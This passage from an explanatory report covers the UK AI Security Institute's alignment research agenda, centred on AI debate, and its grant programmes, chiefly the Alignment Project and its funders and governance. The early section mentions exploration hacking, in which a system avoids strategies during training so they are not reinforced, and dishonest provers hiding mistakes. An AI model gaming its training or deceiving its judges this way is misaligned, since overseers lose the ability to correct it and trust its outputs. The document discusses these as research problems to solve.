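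Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed one in which a system called the prover splits its answer into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, states how likely each claim is to be true. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. If the prover has hidden a mistake that neither side can find, the estimator can give low probabilities to many of the claims, and the prover cannot reliably show that any of these probabilities is too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator will win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation.

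With this solution, an honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not overturn the conclusion. The rules reject true arguments that are not stable enough, which protects the judge from being misled but also makes debate less useful.

An early version of the main theorem contained a mistake in the definition of stability. Three university researchers, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed it, and are co-authors on the July 2026 version. Their correction supports the case for stating alignment problems in precise mathematics, because researchers at other institutions can then check and improve the answers.

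Even a perfect theorem would leave other gaps. One is exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training will not reinforce them. AISI hoped that specialists in learning theory, the mathematics of how systems learn, could help rule this out. Human judges may also make systematic mistakes. In earlier experiments, debate improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but it had not done so when debaters and judges had much the same information. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument for alignment from their sketch.

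### Whose bets are on the map

A central research agenda can mislead a whole field if the people who write it choose the wrong approach. AISI initially prioritised debate and honesty. Irving, its chief scientist, had helped invent AI debate in 2018, before he joined the institute, so he understood the method unusually well but was not a neutral judge of it.

A reader who did not expect debate to work raised the issue in a comment under the team's post, but was glad that the exercise still produced problems that would be "broadly useful". Someone who started from another method, such as learning from human feedback, would ask different questions. The team agreed that some of the ideas should be useful even if debate fails. It added that the exercise had made exploration hacking seem a larger part of the alignment problem than it had thought.

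That answer is partly convincing. Exploration hacking could undermine many methods that train AI systems through rewards, so a solution would be widely useful. But four of the six theoretical problems in AISI's post concern debate or the stability it requires. If debate fails, much of the work on those four may be wasted.

AISI later broadened its list. *Our priority research areas*, written for applicants to its alignment fund, sorts questions by academic discipline. AISI acknowledged that some fields had more detail mainly because its staff and collaborators had concentrated on them, and cautioned that this did not indicate importance. It also welcomed projects outside the list. Even so, researchers will find it easier to write a proposal about a precisely stated problem than a vague one, so the areas AISI chose early may still attract more applications.

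Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law in York, criticised the sketches themselves. They wrote that in industries such as aviation, engineers develop a safety case from the first designs until the system goes out of use. Researchers on frontier AI have mostly used safety cases to argue, just before release, that tests found nothing dangerous. Aeroplanes are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout development, not simply because the planes pass tests.

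This criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which relies on how a company trains its agent and requires training to continue during use. But the sketch begins with a model that already exists, so a map based on it will omit research on earlier decisions, such as whether a company should build a certain kind of model. AISI has since paid more attention to this stage, and warned in its October 2026 article on best practice that risks were emerging earlier, during development.

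Some critics doubt that any such list of problems will be enough. gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, recorded a debate that August between Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky thought that current human institutions probably could not align superintelligent systems, and Irving strongly disagreed.

Irving no longer relies mainly on one approach. In June 2026 he and two colleagues from the alignment team, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts, joined researchers from another organisation to announce Resolution, a nonprofit that will pursue several approaches at once. The founders wrote that they knew of none that was "highly likely to succeed" alone. AISI's 2025 agenda had said it expected to broaden its alignment work, so this extends the original plan more than it reverses it. Still, it suggests that the reader was right to worry about the focus on debate.

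AISI called the agenda a snapshot of its priorities, but its blog had listed no second edition by late October 2026. Researchers who want to know the institute's current priorities have to look at its newer publications and the projects it funds.

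## Paying academics to work on the institute's questions, 2024 to 2026

AISI began offering grants to outside researchers in 2024, a year before it published its research agenda. Its first programme, the Systemic Safety Grants, covered the risks of putting AI into systems that societies depend on, such as financial markets, healthcare and energy grids. Ministers announced the programme at the AI summit in Seoul that May, with up to £8.5 million in funding. In October they opened a first phase of £4 million, with a limit of £200,000 per project. AISI funded 20 projects, according to its *Grants* page.

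The programme funded research on how AI systems interact with their social, economic and technical surroundings, and on how to keep them safe and predictable at large scale. The subject is close to what AISI's 2025 agenda calls societal resilience, so AISI was paying outsiders to study it before it published that agenda. AISI steered this first programme mainly by choosing the theme.

AISI took a closer role in the Challenge Fund, which it opened on 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after changing its name. The fund offered grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for work on four security challenges. These included people getting round the safeguards on AI models and failures that disrupt hospitals or banks. Researchers at universities and nonprofits in any country could apply, and they could propose ideas outside the four challenges, but the work had to be something that would not happen without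 the grant.

Applicants first sent a short outline, and AISI took two to four weeks to choose a shortlist. It then gave each shortlisted applicant a Research Sponsor, an AISI expert who helped rework the proposal over about two weeks. AISI decided within four weeks of the full application. It paid the winners monthly in arrears, once they had reported on agreed milestones, and expected them to attend regular progress meetings.

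### The Alignment Project

AISI used much the same process for a far larger fund, the Alignment Project, which it opened on 30 July 2025. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the initial backing at over £15 million. Most grants would be between £50,000 and £1 million. Researchers could also get advice from AISI and a share of up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon. Companies could apply too, but private investors would fund them in return for equity.

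The fund covered two broad questions: how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. AISI arranged the more detailed questions by discipline, from the most theoretical to the most practical, and suggested that readers go straight to their own field.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101. Irving, then its chief scientist, appealed for donors on social media, writing that about 100 of the applications were very promising and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short. In February 2026 AISI announced the first 60 awards and £12 million of new money, which brought the total to £27 million. The average is about £450,000 per project. The UK government's *OpenAI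 and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* confirmed the total and said the projects were in eight countries.

### Where AISI can change what researchers study

AISI described the procedure in two documents for applicants, *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). AISI staff had some influence over the research at almost every step.

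| Step | Who acts | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Call for proposals | AISI | Which questions researchers see |
| First review | Research Sponsors | Which proposals survive |
| Reworking, three to four weeks | Applicant and Research Sponsor | Scope, methods and budget |
| Final decision | A panel without the sponsors, then a selection board | Which projects get money |
| The research itself | Recipient and Research Sponsor | Milestones and, in some cases, publication |

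About seven in eight applications failed at the first review, whereas more than half of those shortlisted won a grant. AISI scheduled one week for this review, from 10 to 17 September. Applicants had at most 500 words to explain the problem and their solution, and those who failed received no individual feedback. An unfamiliar idea may do badly under these conditions, because there is little space to explain it and little time to assess it.

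Reviewers required every proposal to pass five criteria: relevance to the fund's objectives, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and the team's ability to deliver. Actionability meant producing something others could use, and AISI asked applicants to consider the needs of industry and regulators. A mathematician with a deep but purely abstract result might therefore struggle, although AISI told applicants it had no preference between theory and experiment.

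The Research Sponsor then advised on the project's scope, objectives, methods and costs. Suppose a computer scientist wants to study how several AI systems check one another's work. A sponsor from the alignment team might suggest focusing on debate, for which AISI already has a list of open problems. The applicant could refuse, but would be rejecting advice from the organisation that runs the fund.

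AISI kept sponsors off the final panel to prevent "advocacy bias", the risk that they would favour projects they had helped to write. This is sensible, but it does less to limit sponsors' influence over the research, since they help to reshape proposals before the panel sees them. The guidance also guarantees only that the panel is independent of the sponsors, which is weaker than independence from AISI.

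Once a project starts, the sponsor typically holds monthly calls with the researchers. The researchers own any intellectual property they create, but the fund gets a free worldwide licence to use it. Grant terms are usually not negotiable. Paying by milestone makes it easy to see whether public money is producing anything, but it can discourage a team from following an unexpected result halfway through.

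For newcomers, the help may be worth the loss of freedom, because a physicist entering the field could easily spend a year on a question that someone had already answered.

### Three of the funded projects

AISI described three of the 60 projects in its February announcement. Two of them come from people whose main field is not AI safety, as AISI had recommended when it argued for coordinating research.

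The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. They will model how a system's behaviour adapts to its user's preferences over time, and the trade-offs that result. They will also study "memory design", which builds on the fact that a developer can deliberately make an AI system forget something. For example, a buyer's AI agent might inspect a seller's secret data, decide what it is worth, and then erase it from memory, which a seller could not rely on a human buyer to do.

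At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. A typical optimiser can produce a good model, but it is hard to predict which of many possible models it will produce. Silverstein and her colleague G. Bruno De Luca developed Energy Conserving Descent, a method designed to follow a known probability distribution. In the project, Silverstein and Ganguli will test the method at a meaningful scale and study whether developers can use this predictability to steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions.

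The third project belongs to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio. Its "Scientist AI" has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone. The system also tracks where its information came from and how reliable it is.

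Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, whose members, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI), "will guide the direction and research focus" of the fund. AISI's published procedure gives the board no part in scoring applications, and AISI told applicants it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. LawZero's work is also clearly suited to a fund of this kind. Still, AISI could have addressed the question of a conflict of interest by explaining in its announcement how it had handled LawZero's application.

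It is too early to judge the results of most projects. AISI recommended that they last between six months and two years, so many that began in 2026 will run into 2027 or 2028.

### Companies that pay for research on their own products

The founding backers included Anthropic, Amazon, Canadian and British public bodies, and several philanthropic funders. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million, a fifth of the total. The government did not publish separate figures for Anthropic or Microsoft in its two announcements.

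AISI's guidance told applicants that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", so funders could influence the choice of projects. At least one funder set conditions on its money. Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, reported that the Canadian AI Safety Institute was contributing up to $1 million specifically for Canadian research.

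OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant did not influence the existing selection process and would pay for more projects that had already passed review. The timing supports this, since AISI had drawn up its shortlist months before OpenAI's contribution became public, but it does not show whether OpenAI had any say over which shortlisted projects its money would support. Anthropic was a partner from the start, so the timing argument does not apply to it.

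Company money is less likely to buy favourable results in alignment research than in a drug trial paid for by the drug's maker, because most alignment research develops methods rather than judging a particular product. A proof about debate is right or wrong whoever paid for it. But some findings would be unwelcome to every AI company, above all evidence that nobody can yet align very powerful systems. A researcher who hopes for another grant has a reason to state such a finding gently, even if no funder ever asks for that.

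The rules are weakest on publication. AISI told applicants that any restrictions on publishing would depend on the project and its funder, and that they should clarify the requirements with the funder before releasing results. A standard guarantee that no company can delay or block a paper would have been better.

Without the companies' money, however, the fund would have supported fewer projects. A company that gives through AISI is also further removed from the academics than one that awards grants itself. The harder problem is that AISI relies on the goodwill of OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models, and now also for part of the budget of its largest grant programme.

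Such gifts are becoming larger. In October, Carrillo (2026) reported in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* that NVIDIA would provide $50 million of computing power a year for five years. One year of this computing power is worth more than the entire first round of the Alignment Project.

### Does the Haldane principle apply?

Britain has an old rule, known as the Haldane principle, that politicians should not choose research projects. It is named after Lord Haldane, whose committee reported on the organisation of government in 1918. The committee recommended that departments supervise the research they need for their own work, and that an autonomous body control general research. The modern principle grew out of the recommendation on general research.

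Parliament put the principle into law in section 103 of the Higher Education and Research Act 2017. The Act describes it as the view that decisions on individual research proposals are best made after evaluating their quality and likely impact, for example through peer review. Ministers must have regard to the principle when they give money or directions to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes much of Britain's public research funding.

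The legal duty therefore covers the relationship between ministers and UKRI, not a fund that a ministry runs itself, as DSIT did through AISI. UKRI backs the Alignment Project alongside others, but the Act does not prevent it from joining other organisations' programmes.

The principle applies more broadly as a convention, and AISI mostly respected it in this wider sense. Expert reviewers assessed the proposals, and AISI's procedure gives ministers no vote on individual projects. The principle has always allowed ministers to set broad priorities, such as more research on AI safety.

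AISI fits less easily into Haldane's division between research that a government needs for its own work and general science, which his committee would have left to an autonomous body. AISI pays for both. A study of how criminals evade a model's safeguards is plainly the first kind, and a new theory of optimisers is the second. AISI's staff are civil servants who write the questions, choose the shortlist and help to shape the proposals. Their move to the Cabinet Office has also brought them closer to the prime minister.

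### Directed grants and open calls

In UKRI's open calls, researchers choose their own subject, though UKRI also runs programmes on set themes. Other academics review each proposal, and a panel then ranks the proposals. UKRI's staff organise the process but do not steer applicants towards particular questions.

The best argument for open calls is that no one knows in advance where the important ideas will come from. When researchers choose their own subjects, many will choose badly, but they are unlikely to all make the same mistake. A fund guided by a single view of the field can repeat one mistake across all its grants, and AISI's early emphasis on debate shows how this could happen. Open calls also protect unpopular work. An academic who thinks AISI's whole approach is wrong would do better to apply to UKRI than to ask AISI for a Research Sponsor.

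AISI's approach works better when time is short and the work has to fit together. Peer reviewers in mathematics may see little merit in a theorem that only matters as one step in an argument about AI, and reviewers in computer science may find it too theoretical. AISI can recognise the theorem's value because it knows the other steps. It can also decide quickly. The Challenge Fund's timetable allowed about ten weeks from first outline to decision if the applicant took the usual two weeks to finish the proposal.

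The two systems can work side by side. Charlotte Deane, who heads UKRI's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, welcomed the Alignment Project at its launch as a way of "strengthening the coherence" of British AI research. They work best together if open calls remain large enough to fund researchers who disagree with AISI, because a researcher with only one possible funder has little choice of subject.

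### The second round that did not open

When the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the first Alignment Project awards in February 2026, it promised that applications for the next round would open that summer, but they did not. By August, AISI had said on the project's website, without giving a reason, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

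In the meantime, the government had merged AISI's parent department, DSIT, with the business department in July (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). Several of the people who had built the Alignment Project had also decided to leave. Either change could have delayed a second round, but AISI mentions neither in its notice.

Irving and two colleagues left for Resolution, the nonprofit they had announced in June, and more of the institute's alignment researchers were to follow. Irving is now Resolution's cofounder and chief scientist, according to the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

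Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder, committed $108 million and will add $52 million if Resolution hires well and needs the computing power. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. The $108 million alone is about three times what the Alignment Project distributed to 60 teams.

Resolution's founders, who helped to run the Alignment Project, argued for concentrating researchers in one organisation, with a large base in Berkeley, California. They think superintelligence may arrive within a few years. If groups working on different approaches exchange ideas only every six months, they will have very few chances to learn from one another before then. This argument is awkward for the Alignment Project, which spread its money over eight countries. But the founders did not call the project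 a failure, and they expect universities and small nonprofits to keep producing great research.

They also saw a risk that their plan would leave fewer opportunities for beginners, because Resolution intends to hire experienced researchers and does not currently plan to train people who still need a lot of guidance. AISI's grants gave newcomers expert advice as well as money, and some of the experts best able to give that advice have now moved to Resolution. Resolution will have a small budget for grants to outside researchers, so former AISI staff will again help choose which outside projects to fund, this time with private money.

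AISI itself is not short of funds. HM Treasury's October 2026 plan gave it a further £120 million. The plan also included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will receive up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The Treasury did not specify how much of AISI's new money, if any, would go to academics.
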